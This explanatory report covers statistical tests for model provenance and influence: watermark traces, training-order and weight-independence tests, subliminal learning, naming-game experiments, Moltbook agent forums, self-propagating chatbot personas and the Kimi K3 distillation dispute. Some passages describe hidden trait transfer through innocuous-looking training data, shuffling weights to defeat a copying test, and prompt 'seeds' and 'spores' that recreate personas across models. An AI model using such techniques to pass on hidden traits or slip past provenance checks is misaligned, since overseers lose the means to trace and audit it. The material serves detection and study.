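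*WoE Wrote It?* (2026) studies a more realistic case, in which a watermark is built into a teacher model's weights and students learn from about 40,000 of its texts. The test flagged 79% to 81% of the individual texts these students wrote, compared with 1.3% to 1.4% of texts by control students, which had learned from an unmarked version of the same teacher on the same prompts. A single flagged text therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 60.

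*Watermark Basins* (2026) covers cases where the investigator can see only the suspect's outputs and has no record of its training text. Its method prepares teacher text under the real key and under decoy keys drawn in the same way. The decoys can serve the same purpose as the random reorderings. If the suspect fits the real key better than all 999 decoys, p = 0.001. According to the paper, a negative result applies only to the subject area tested, since the suspect may have learned from the teacher's answers on other subjects.

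Even a clear trace of the watermark, like a reproduced canary, doesn't show how the text reached B. A third model trained on A might also have passed on a weaker version of the watermark.

### Who can check for a watermark

Some commercial models now have watermarks. Google uses one called SynthID-Text in Gemini (Sander, Chang and colleagues, *TextSeal*, 2026). Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future Claude models would use a version of the same method (*How Claude's text watermark works*). It promises to mark output at launch for models released in the EU on or after 2 August 2026 (*How Claude marks AI-generated content*), and has said it will add the watermark to older models over the following months.

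These watermarks don't favour a fixed share of the vocabulary. They use the key in place of the random numbers that normally decide between tokens. TextSeal, Meta's watermark, builds on a simple version of this idea. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate a number R between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the highest value of R^(1/probability). Suppose a model gives "river" 60% and "thief" 40%, and their R values are 0.5 and 0.7:

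- river: 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.31
- thief: 0.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.41

The model writes "thief" this time, but over many contexts it still writes "river" 60% of the time. The detector adds up −ln(1 − R) for the tokens in a text. For unmarked text, this sum averages 1 per token and its full distribution is known, so the test's false-positive rate can be calculated exactly. When a model is almost certain of the next token, R has little effect on which token it picks. Anthropic warns that its watermark is therefore weaker in factual passages and code, and that detection works poorly on short texts.

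TextSeal's watermark also passes to student models trained on watermarked text. However, *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models needed many examples to learn watermarks that barely distort the text, and that fine-tuning on normal text removed the learned watermarks.

Outsiders mostly can't run these tests because AI companies closely guard their keys and detectors, as Stellman (2026) explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. If the Gemini outputs in the dispute over DeepSeek's R1-0528 carried SynthID, only Google could have looked for a trace of it in DeepSeek's public weights. A company testing its own accusation should commit to one key beforehand, for example by giving it to a neutral party, because trying several keys and reporting the best result would bring back the multiple-testing problem.

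### The order of the training data

A developer that never used a watermark may still have a record of how it shuffled its training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use this record to test whether someone built B from A's weights. (A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has erased and written over.) The test has four steps:

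1. Take a random sample of A's training examples and note when A saw each one.
2. Measure the log-probability that B gives to each example.
3. Subtract the log-probability from an unrelated reference model, because some texts are easy for any model to predict.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the results and the training order.

The correlation should be near zero if B is independent of A's training, and positive if B derives from A. Its distribution under independence is known, so the software can calculate the p-value without reordering anything.

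Even for real descendants, the correlation is usually only 0.001 to 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. Chance correlations have a standard deviation of about 1/√n for n examples. A correlation of 0.01 is therefore one standard deviation from zero with 10,000 examples, which could easily happen by chance, but ten standard deviations from zero with a million examples.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from the public Pythia and OLMo models. The p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. The three Pythia models with the weakest results escaped detection, but they had also become much worse at predicting ordinary text. The test also suggested that one Pythia model's documentation was wrong. Its makers said they had trained it on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but its probabilities followed the order of the data in the original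 version (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰).

The same paper shows why output similarity is a poor substitute. The researchers measured how often other models' outputs matched those of Pythia-1.4b:

| Model compared with Pythia-1.4b | Real relationship | Output similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A version fine-tuned on technical documentation | Descendant | 0.771 |
| Pythia-1.4b-deduped | Trained separately on nearly the same text | 0.798 |

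The separate model scored higher on similarity than the descendant. An earlier method that compares such scores with those of reference models would have given p ≈ 0.00001 for the separate model and wrongly classified it as a relative. The reference models were a poor baseline for this pair because they came from other developers and lacked a near-total overlap with Pythia's training text.

The choice of reference model also affects the power of the training-order test, but it doesn't raise the false-positive rate as long as the reference is independent of A's training order. With 20 million tokens from one Pythia model, the p-value was 8 × 10⁻²⁰ when the reference was a close sibling, 0.008 when it was Llama 3 8B, and 0.21 with no reference. A poor reference may therefore cause the test to miss a real connection.

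If B's service returns only text, the investigator can ask B to continue each example, then record whether the next token is correct. With 3 million examples and one attempt at each, this method gave p = 0.00016 for an OLMo model. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a full test would have cost about $180 at the May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini.

Already published text, such as a social media account's posts, is much harder to test. One version of the test counts short runs of words that the text shares with each part of A's training data. Even for unmodified Pythia outputs, the median p-value was 0.3 with 640,000 tokens and fell to 0.002 only with 6.4 million. Another version repeats the last part of A's training several times with the data in a new order, then checks whether the text is unusually probable under the original model compared with the retrained copies. On tiny models trained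 on children's stories, 320 tokens were enough for p < 0.001. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-weight OLMo model, the median p-value was 0.0014, but results varied widely because only two retrained copies were available. These p-values are also approximate, since exact ones would require many more copies.

The main obstacle is that most companies don't publish their training data, let alone its order. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a company could disclose the order of just one part, such as the Wikipedia articles. That would be enough for an outsider to check the result.

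To show that B came from A, the investigator also needs the order of the data from training that only A received. If A and B both began as Llama, the order of Llama's training data may show up in both. The experiments concern models that inherited weights, so they don't show how well the test would detect a student that learned only from A's outputs.

### Comparing the weights

When both models' weights are public, an investigator can check directly whether the models share a starting point. Before training, a developer sets a model's weights to random numbers. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, and swapping two of them along with their connections doesn't change what the model writes. A unit's position in its layer is therefore an accident of the random start.

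Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, use the arbitrary order of a model's hidden units as their random choice. Their software pairs each hidden unit in model A with a similar unit in model B. If someone fine-tuned B from A, unit 17 in A will usually pair with unit 17 in B. If the models started separately, unit 17 in A is equally likely to pair with a unit in any position in B. With only five units, all five would match by chance once in 120 cases. In a real model, with far more units, a near-perfect match by chance is practically impossible. The software calculates a p-value for each layer and then combines them.

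This test doesn't count shared training data or distillation into a model with fresh random weights as dependence. A positive result therefore points to copied weights, but B may have learned from A's outputs even if the result is negative.

Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. The p-value for one descendant of Llama 2 was too small for the computer to represent, even after the descendant had trained on another 750 billion tokens. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derived from Llama 2 70B.

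As a control, the researchers trained two OLMo models on the same dataset, with different starting weights and data orders. After 18 billion tokens, the p-values from the test's two main versions were 0.82 and 0.14, as expected for independent models. Comparing models' outputs, by contrast, can be misleading. Code Llama, which Meta built from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its next-token probabilities than the separately trained Llama 1 did.

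Someone who copies a model can defeat the basic test by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's outputs. Zhu and colleagues developed a second version that pairs the two models' units twice, using two different signals inside each layer, and checks whether the pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so they still agree. This version also works on models with different architectures, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had become the layers of Llama 3.2 3B. It has no mathematical guarantee, but on 141 independent pairs its results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be.

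The three kinds of test respond to different relationships:

| Relationship between A and B | Watermark trace | Training order | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the same web text | No | No | No |
| B learned from A's outputs, starting from fresh weights | Yes, if they carried a watermark | Unknown | No |
| B began as a copy of A | Not reliably | Yes | Yes |
| A and B both began as copies of a third model | No | Only with the third model's order | Yes |

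### The claim that Huawei copied Qwen

In July 2025, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* accused Huawei of making its Pangu Pro MoE model by "upcycling" Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. To upcycle an ordinary model, a developer copies its layers to create the experts and then continues training.

The evidence was that the two models had similar summary statistics. The method measures how widely the weights are spread in each layer, which gives a profile of the model from first layer to last. The two models' profiles had a widely reported correlation of 0.927. The paper also found similar distributions in the models' feed-forward layers, and described such a match as extremely unlikely for independent models.

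Huawei denied that it had built Pangu Pro by further training another company's model. Critics objected that unrelated models could also score highly on this measure.

That objection is plausible, because a correlation compares only the shapes of the two profiles. In an invented example, the spread across four layers is 0.010, 0.012, 0.015 and 0.019 in one model and 0.020, 0.023, 0.031 and 0.037 in another. The correlation is 0.99, although the profiles share only a rise with depth. If ordinary training tends to produce such a rise, many unrelated pairs will score above 0.9, so 0.927 means little without the scores of many pairs known to be independent. For the feed-forward layers, the paper takes its expected level of variation from two Qwen models that differ substantially, but one such pair can't show how often unrelated models look alike.

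Zhu and colleagues discuss a similar problem with the raw distance between two models' weights, which earlier researchers had found unreliable because related models were sometimes farther apart than unrelated ones. They made it a usable test by comparing the distance with those from 99 random rearrangements of one model's units. In the results they list for Llama 2 7B, the four related models all had p = 0.01, the lowest possible value, and the four unrelated ones ranged from 0.26 to 0.98.

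*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* acknowledges that Pangu uses a different tokenizer from Qwen and that Huawei reports training it on 13 trillion tokens. The paper takes the similarity between the two models as proof that even this much training can't erase a model's origin, but that assumes Pangu came from Qwen, which is the point in dispute.

The paired-unit test would be more informative here because it can compare models with different architectures. If Pangu's experts began as pieces of Qwen's layers, many of their hidden units should still pair up consistently. A clear match would be strong evidence of copied weights. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because 13 trillion tokens of further training would be about 17 times what the Llama 2 descendant received.

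### Influence without visible similarity

Controlled experiments can also show that one model influenced another when their texts have no obvious feature in common. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describe the usual procedure:

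1. Give the teacher a trait, for example with a system prompt that says it loves cats.
2. Ask it to do something unrelated, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and remove any answers that refer to the trait.
3. Fine-tune the student on the remaining answers.
4. Ask the student questions about the trait, such as what its favourite animal is.

In one of the original experiments, GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time. This rose to more than 60% after training on numbers generated by a copy that had been told to love owls. Control models trained on numbers from a copy without that instruction showed no such increase.

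The controls matter because the teacher and student began as the same model, which would normally count as a common source. The control students also began as that model, and the researchers trained them the same way. Only the teacher's outputs differed, so the change in the student fits the definition of influence.

A shared starting model also seems to be important for the effect itself. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* proposes that the system prompt shifts the teacher's activations in a particular direction and the student learns to reproduce the shift. In a model trained from a different random initialization, the same direction may have nothing to do with cats. Subliminal learning is therefore a greater concern when one company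 builds on another's weights than when both train from scratch.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. They have found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and in small models from Alibaba and Google. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it results from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The paper can't settle the question for OpenAI's models, because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a finding that the trait disappears when the student's system prompt differs between training and testing. In contrast, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed chains in which each student taught the next, and found that a trait faded only slowly once it had reached the first student.

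A teacher can influence a student that never reads anything the teacher wrote. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained students only on their own outputs, scored by a judge model with a hidden trait. The trait could pass to the students, but it stopped doing so when the researchers removed just the difference between this judge's scores and another judge's. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) deliberately uses scores to leave a detectable watermark in the student, with an evaluator that favours certain forms of answer and ways of solving problems.

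An investigator could easily miss this kind of influence. A search of the student's training text for owls would find only numbers, and a comparison of the two models' product descriptions might show nothing unusual. Asking both models about their favourite animals might not help either, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes acquire a related trait instead of the teacher's own. A low similarity score therefore can't rule out influence.

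## Testing models that are in contact while they run

Models can also influence each other while they run, through messages, a page they both edit, or text that a user pastes from one to the other. This influence is easier to test for than influence through training, because an investigator can often disconnect the models and run them again.

### More matches than separate runs predict

In a simple case, models A and B each choose between X and Y. When they run separately, A picks X in 60% of runs and B picks it in 50%. By the match-rate formula for separate models, their choices should match in 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 50% of paired runs. The investigator then connects them and records 1,000 runs, each starting from a fresh context. By chance alone, the match rate would have a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points.

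- If they match in 52% of runs, z = 0.02 / 0.0158 ≈ 1.3. Chance produces a gap at least this large in about a fifth of such experiments.
- If they match in 62%, z = 0.12 / 0.0158 ≈ 7.6, which chance practically never produces.

The 52% result doesn't rule out influence. The investigator would need about 4,900 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of 2 points.

With matches in 62% of runs, the runs might divide as follows. The numbers in brackets are what we would expect if each model had made each choice just as often, but independently of the other model.

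| | B picks X | B picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| A picks X | 360 (300) | 240 (300) |
| A picks Y | 140 (200) | 260 (200) |

B picks X in 60% of the runs where A picks X (360/600) but only 35% of the runs where A picks Y (140/400). So the two models' answers vary together from run to run, which shared habits alone can't explain.

Matches can also increase without this dependence. If both models read a page whose heading favours X, each might pick X in 80% of runs. They would then match in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of runs, compared with the 50% calculated from the solo runs, even if neither model saw the other's answer. The investigator should therefore recalculate the expected rate from the choices made during contact, as in the table. Here it would also be 68%, leaving no excess.

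But that baseline misses influence that is the same in every run. If A always recommends X and B always follows, they match in 100% of runs, and the expected rate is also 100%. An investigator therefore also needs a baseline from B's solo runs. If B picked X only half the time in those runs, its choices changed when it was in contact with A.

### Controls

| Control | What the investigator does | What it helps rule out |
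|---|---|---|
| Solo runs | Gives each model the same task without a partner | Habits the models already had |
| Shuffled partners | Compares A's answer in one run with B's in another | Anything that is the same in every run, such as the prompt |
| Replayed messages | Gives B a stored message from A | Influence of B on A |
| Altered messages | Changes one detail in A's message | B's answer having nothing to do with that detail |
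| Randomised contact | Connects some pairs and not others by coin flip | Similar models having sought each other out |
| Same news withheld from both | Switches off search and other outside sources | Both models reacting to the same event |

Altering A's messages is the test that comes closest to the definition of influence. If B picks X in 70% of runs when A's message recommends X, but in 40% when the investigator has changed the recommendation to Y, then B's outputs would have been different if A's had been. The investigator can also write the messages from scratch. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), a model reads its colleagues' opinions before deciding which fruit to display in a room. In one version of the prompt, the colleagues have checked the wall colour and lighting, and in another they haven't seen the room. If the model follows both groups equally often,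 it isn't responding to what they know. Scripted messages can show only that B can be influenced, because A might never write anything like them.

A replay has to reproduce everything that B saw, including text the other model never received. The agents in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) first acknowledge their instructions, and this acknowledgement stays in their private history throughout the game. The study's replay software rebuilds that history. Replaying only the messages between agents would test B in a slightly different context.

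Outside news can produce matches that look very much like the effect of contact. Suppose both models search the web, and the news favours X on half of the days. Each model picks X in 80% of runs on those days and in 20% of runs on the other days. They match 68% of the time on every day, but each picks X in half of all runs, so the calculation predicts only 50%. Shuffling partners removes this effect only if the shuffle stays within the same day. A shuffle also can't replace actually changing who meets whom. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) makes this point about its own analysis, and notes that a reply links two posts in a conversation without showing what caused the second.

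### The naming game

The most disputed experiment on models in contact is the naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in Science Advances in 2025). Each group had 24 agents, all copies of one model. The software repeatedly paired agents at random, and each picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt gave each agent the rules, the list in random order and a record of its last five interactions. It mentioned one other player but not the group.

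The models tested were Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At first, agents often chose different letters, but each group eventually settled on one. This took about 15 rounds for every model except Llama 2, which was slower. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The clearest evidence of influence comes from what Llama 3.1 did after its first interaction when the only choices were Q and M:

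| Agent's own choice | Partner's choice | Agent picks M next |
|---|---|---|
| Q | Q | 0.3% |
| Q | M | 95.1% |
| M | M | 99.0% |
| M | Q | 0.5% |

When an agent had picked Q, its partner's choice changed the probability that it would pick M next from 0.3% to 95.1%. This is equivalent to an altered-message test and leaves little doubt that the agents influenced each other.

When the list contained the whole alphabet, groups settled on A because single agents already strongly preferred it. When the choice was between Q and M, Llama 3.1 had no detectable preference at first, picking M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials. By the third interaction it picked M 56.3% of the time, because it treated the letters differently after similar histories. After failing with M and then Q, it returned to M in 84.8% of cases, but after failing with Q and then M, it returned to Q in only 45.1%. Groups therefore settled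 on M more often than Q. Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, since testing a single agent on its first choice wouldn't reveal it.

Collective bias can make two groups agree even when neither influenced the other. Suppose M wins in 90% of groups. Two groups that never meet will then settle on the same letter 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), although a baseline from single agents predicts about 50%. A claim that one group influenced another therefore needs a baseline from whole groups that had no contact. Each group also counts as one observation, however many of its agents agree.

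Ashery and colleagues also introduced agents that always used the letter a group had not chosen. With enough of these agents, the whole group switched. The share required ranged from 2% in one Llama 3 condition (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one without these agents.

### The objection and the reply

Barrie and Törnberg (2025) raised two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. The first concerns a rule in the simulation code that, after a success, cuts an agent's stored list of names to the one that matched. They argue that this makes later rounds favour the same name, so the agreement is trivial.

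Their second objection is that the models may know the game from their training data. The researchers showed 14 models the rules and asked each one ten times whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. GPT-4.1 classified the answers, and the researchers checked its classifications. Most models recognised a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice. They were worse at predicting how the game would end, though many managed it. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the agents could be reproducing published findings instead of developing a convention themselves.

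Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the rule is a standard part of naming games. It helps two agents agree, but different pairs may agree on different letters, and persisting with those letters can delay agreement across the group. The rule also treats all letters alike, so it can't explain why one letter wins more often.

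The published results support the claim that the code did not force the agents' choices. In the two-letter test, Llama 3.1 repeated a successful choice 99.4% of the time, so it sometimes picked the other letter. Whole groups of Llama 3.1 agents also abandoned a letter that had succeeded in every round they remembered. Neither could have happened if the code had left the agents only one option. Running the experiment again without the rule would test this more directly.

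Ashery and colleagues point out that a model can't work out which letter to pick just by recognising a coordination game from its training data. They also asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and the models always answered one player. If the agents had simply kept their first successful letter, as the models advised Barrie and Törnberg to do, different pairs would have stuck with different letters. The models' answers are weaker evidence than the choices in the game, because a model's description of its strategy may not match what it does.

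The reply also argues that agents following a fixed script wouldn't have switched when the committed minority appeared. That rules out a script that names the winning letter in advance, but not a general rule learned from textbooks, such as repeating a choice after a success and switching after a failure. An agent following that rule would also switch if enough committed agents kept choosing a different letter.

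| Result | Would recognising a coordination game predict it? |
|---|---|
| Agents repeat a successful letter | Yes |
| A group settles on one letter | Partly, since agents also have to adapt to partners with other letters |
| A committed minority changes the group's letter | Partly, if agents also know to switch after failures |
| M wins more often than Q | No |
| Llama 3.1 groups abandon the weaker letter on their own | No |

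Barrie and Törnberg make a good case that agreement alone doesn't show that the models invented a social behaviour, but they haven't shown that the agents didn't influence each other. Even if a model learned from a textbook to copy its partner after a failure, its answer still changes when its partner's answer changes. The results on particular letters are the strongest evidence that the interactions mattered, though the models' uneven treatment of Q and M may come from training.

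The experiment can't show how models from separate developers affect one another, because every group contained copies of a single model. Ashery and colleagues leave mixed groups to future work. Researchers still use the design. *Indirect tipping* (2026), for example, reuses the prompt template with a memory of three interactions. Newer models' training data may include accounts of the original experiment and the dispute, which makes the problem of prior knowledge harder to avoid.

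### Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is an online forum where AI agents post, comment and vote. People set up the agents, mostly with software called OpenClaw, and give them files describing their personality and interests. Within days of the opening, screenshots of agents discussing their consciousness and founding a crustacean-themed religion had spread widely, and many people took them as signs of a shared culture.

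Some of the similarity had a simpler source, the platform's own instruction file. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that 17.2% of posts before an early shutdown of the site referred to "my human", a phrase the file used when it suggested topics for posts. Two agents could therefore both write about "my human" without reading each other's posts.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested for influence directly. Whenever an agent commented on a post, they compared that post with the 20 posts the agent had written before commenting and the 20 it wrote afterwards:

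change = average similarity after the comment − average similarity before it

The researchers repeated the calculation with random same-day posts that the agent hadn't commented on, to control for news and fashions. Both sets of changes were centred on zero and largely overlapped. Agents also didn't move closer to their own highly rated posts than they did with shuffled ratings.

This is good evidence against a large, lasting effect on the average agent's posts, but much weaker evidence against brief or narrow influence. If an agent borrowed an idea for one of its next 20 posts, raising that post's similarity from 0.2 to 0.8, the average across the 20 would rise by only 0.03. The test also leaves out comments, where a response to another agent is most likely to appear.

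Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 of the site's topical forums for up to 18 weeks. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 of them and less alike in eight. But none of the 12 showed a significant increase in similarity when the researchers looked only at agents active in at least ten of the weeks, which weakens the case that members had influenced one another.

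A forum's posts can become more similar without any agent changing. If half the agents write about payments and half about poetry, the remaining posts will be more alike once the poetry agents leave. Consistent with this, newcomers' first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to the forum they joined and 0.34 to another forum chosen at random. Agents whose posts were closer to the forum's average also stayed slightly longer, 3.69 weeks compared with 3.40.

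Li, Han and colleagues conclude that agents were sorted into suitable forums and mostly didn't adapt to them. The newcomer result doesn't fully establish this, because an agent may read a forum's posts and be influenced by them before writing its first one. The long-term members could also have adapted before the measurements began. The researchers had no access to the agents' system prompts, which may have told some agents what to write about. They cite a proof by Shalizi and Thomas that sorting and influence generally can't be separated in purely observational network data. Assigning agents to forums at random would solve this problem.

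*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) examines the software that assembles each agent's input. It attributes the agents' output mainly to their identity files, their instructions and the structure of the context, and describes apparent social learning as a short-term response to text in the context. If another agent wrote that text, the response still counts as influence by the definition used here, but the influence may end when the text leaves the context.

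### Human instructions on Moltbook

People could also make agents look alike by telling them what to post. Ning Li cites a 404 Media investigation that reported a security failure allowing humans to post as any agent. Security researchers at Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed.

Ning Li tried to identify human involvement from timing. OpenClaw agents normally wake every few hours, so posts at irregular intervals might mean that a person had stepped in. He divided the standard deviation of each agent's posting intervals by the average interval. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which he treated as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which he treated as human-influenced.

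The measure can misclassify an autonomous agent as human-influenced. An agent that wakes every four hours but posts only a random fifth of the time would score about 0.89 with no human involvement. The site also shut down for 44 hours during the study. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, with one 44-hour gap among 20 intervals, would score about 1.5, unless the calculation left out the gap.

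The shutdown was supposed to validate the measure, but the paper is inconsistent about which agents returned first. It reports that human-influenced agents did, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours. Elsewhere it attributes a later rise in autonomous agents to their resuming before human operators did.

Ning Li also traced six viral themes to the agents that first posted them and found that none was clearly autonomous. But only four of those agents had a usable timing score. Since 15.3% of all agents counted as autonomous, four picked at random would include no autonomous agents about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The platform's poor security and the documented instructions are better reasons to doubt the viral stories. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom the paper cites, traced several popular screenshots to human marketing accounts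 or to posts that didn't exist on the site.

A more controlled platform can remove some of these explanations. On *AI-Gram* (2026), a social network for agents that make images, people can like posts but can't write or comment. People still specified the agents' starting conditions, and agents may share a model. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) gave four agents the same configuration but different models. The two Claude agents wrote more words per contribution than the GPT and Qwen agents and contradicted others more often. This is only suggestive, because there was one agent per model. Still, any test of influence on such a platform should analyze agents that run on the same model separately from those that don't.

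### "Awakened" personas across chatbots

In 2025 many people reported that their chatbot had "awakened" as a conscious being, often with a name and a preoccupation with spirals. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez reports searching hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts for such cases. Almost none dated from before January 2025, and the number rose sharply around the start of April. Most began with ChatGPT 4o, but similar personas also appeared in other companies' chatbots.

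Lopez documents users carrying text between the chatbots, although the similarity might suggest that the chatbots were communicating directly. Users shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out such a persona, and "spores", longer files that let someone recreate a particular persona in another conversation or model. When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, about half produced a persona of the expected kind. Users also had two personas converse by copying each one's replies to the other. Lopez suspects that the elaborate greetings and sign-offs partly served to show users which text to copy.

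Text pasted from ChatGPT into Claude can influence Claude's replies even if the two companies' systems are not connected, and it need not affect anyone else's conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes a user who eventually gave a chatbot a lot of text about AI consciousness, emergence and superintelligence. Someone who saw only a later reply on those subjects could easily mistake the user's material for the chatbot's own ideas.

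One reader of *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that people who believe the personas are sentient may do this copying to help what they see as fellow beings in need.

Lopez thinks ChatGPT 4o sometimes produced these personas without a seed, which would mean that users don't account for every case. Lopez sees the same phenomenon in the "spiritual bliss" that Claude models have expressed. If that is right, shared training text about mysticism and machine consciousness may have given both companies' models similar tendencies. Lopez's collection can't show how common the personas are, because it started from people who had posted about them rather than from a random sample of conversations.

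Several models also gave roughly similar translations when Lopez asked them to interpret a message made of emojis and symbols. Many emojis have conventional meanings that all the models could have learned, so the similarity isn't evidence of a private language. One model's reply was that it found no meaning in the message.

Personas can also reach new models through training. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) studies the early 2023 persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, codenamed Sydney. It compares the stories 12 models tell with an empty system prompt, with Bing's original leaked instructions, and with only the words "You are Sydney". A model that recreates the persona from those three words must be relying on something it learned in training. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to Lopez's post, lists training data, ongoing relationships with users, posts on public platforms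 and messages between AIs as separate routes by which personas spread. It predicts that different kinds of persona will develop for different routes. If personas are still uniform in late 2026, that would count as evidence against its theory.

An altered-message test could distinguish the effect of text that users paste in from a tendency the model already has. The investigator would open fresh sessions with memory and search off, and give some a neutral prompt, some a real seed, and some the same seed with every spiral changed to a ladder. Suppose the neutral prompt produces spirals in 1% of sessions and the real seed in 60%. If the altered seed produces ladders in most sessions and hardly any spirals, the symbol comes from the pasted text. If spirals still appear often even though the altered seed doesn't mention them, the model already associates them with such personas. Repeating the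 test on a model with a training cutoff before 2025 would show whether that association existed before users began posting about spirals in large numbers.

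## The evidence on Kimi K3 and Claude

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a preview of its Kimi K3 model in mid-July 2026. Moonshot said that only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed better overall. Almost immediately, a screenshot spread of K3 output that identified the model as Claude. On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3.

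According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Kratsios said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for the alleged distillation, which switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also accused the company of using restricted Nvidia chips, which has no bearing on whether K3 learned from Claude. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the alleged distillation a "heist". Neither official appears to have published the information behind the charge.

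Several AI experts called the accusations "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that a model's outputs aren't under copyright. Their argument is about whether distillation is theft and leaves open whether it happened. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had been public for only 15 days when K3 came out. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) found no official comment from Moonshot, Anthropic or the Chinese embassy at the time, and neither Moonshot nor Beijing appears to have answered the charge officially by early October. Beijing had called similar earlier complaints "groundless". Moonshot did not disclose K3's training data at launch, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

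### Three claims in one accusation

The statement that Moonshot distilled K3 from Claude can mean at least three things:

1. K3's training data included some text that Claude wrote.
2. Moonshot deliberately collected Claude's outputs on a large scale and used them to train K3.
3. Fable in particular was one of the models it used.

Each claim requires the one before it, so none can be more probable than the one before it. In much of the public argument, people treated evidence for the first claim as if it supported the third.

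### How often K3 called itself Claude

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, asked K3 about its identity repeatedly, in different phrasings. K3 called itself Claude in 7 of 48 samples, or about 15%. The Qwen and GPT models he tested for comparison never called themselves Claude in 48 samples each. With so few samples, K3's true rate on these questions could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 27%, and a comparison model's could be as high as 7%.

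If the samples were independent, a gap this large between K3 and one reference model would occur by chance about once in 80 experiments. But most of K3's Claude claims came from a single phrasing, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with 48 independent samples.

Other testers got different rates. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi quotes a user who put the rate at about one in ten. In a persona study, K3 said it was Claude in 4 of 10 runs on 17 July, when researchers asked who it was with an empty system prompt. When they repeated the test on 20 July, K3 said it was Kimi in all 10 runs, and it made no Claude claims in 40 runs across four versions of the test. The researchers suspect that Moonshot had changed something in the service. Someone who began testing on 20 July would have found nothing unusual, although the model's training history had not changed.

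### What a common source would predict

Recent web text contains many conversations in which an AI assistant gives its name as ChatGPT or Claude. A model trained on that text may give one of these names as its own if its developer doesn't train it firmly on its actual name.

*Some models don't identify with their official name* reports a survey of 102 models, 36 of which gave another model's name at least once when asked questions such as "What is your name?" in English and Chinese (the text also gives the number as 38). DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale did so 77% of the time and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 39% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, said on one prompt that it was ChatGPT and on another that DeepSeek had made it.

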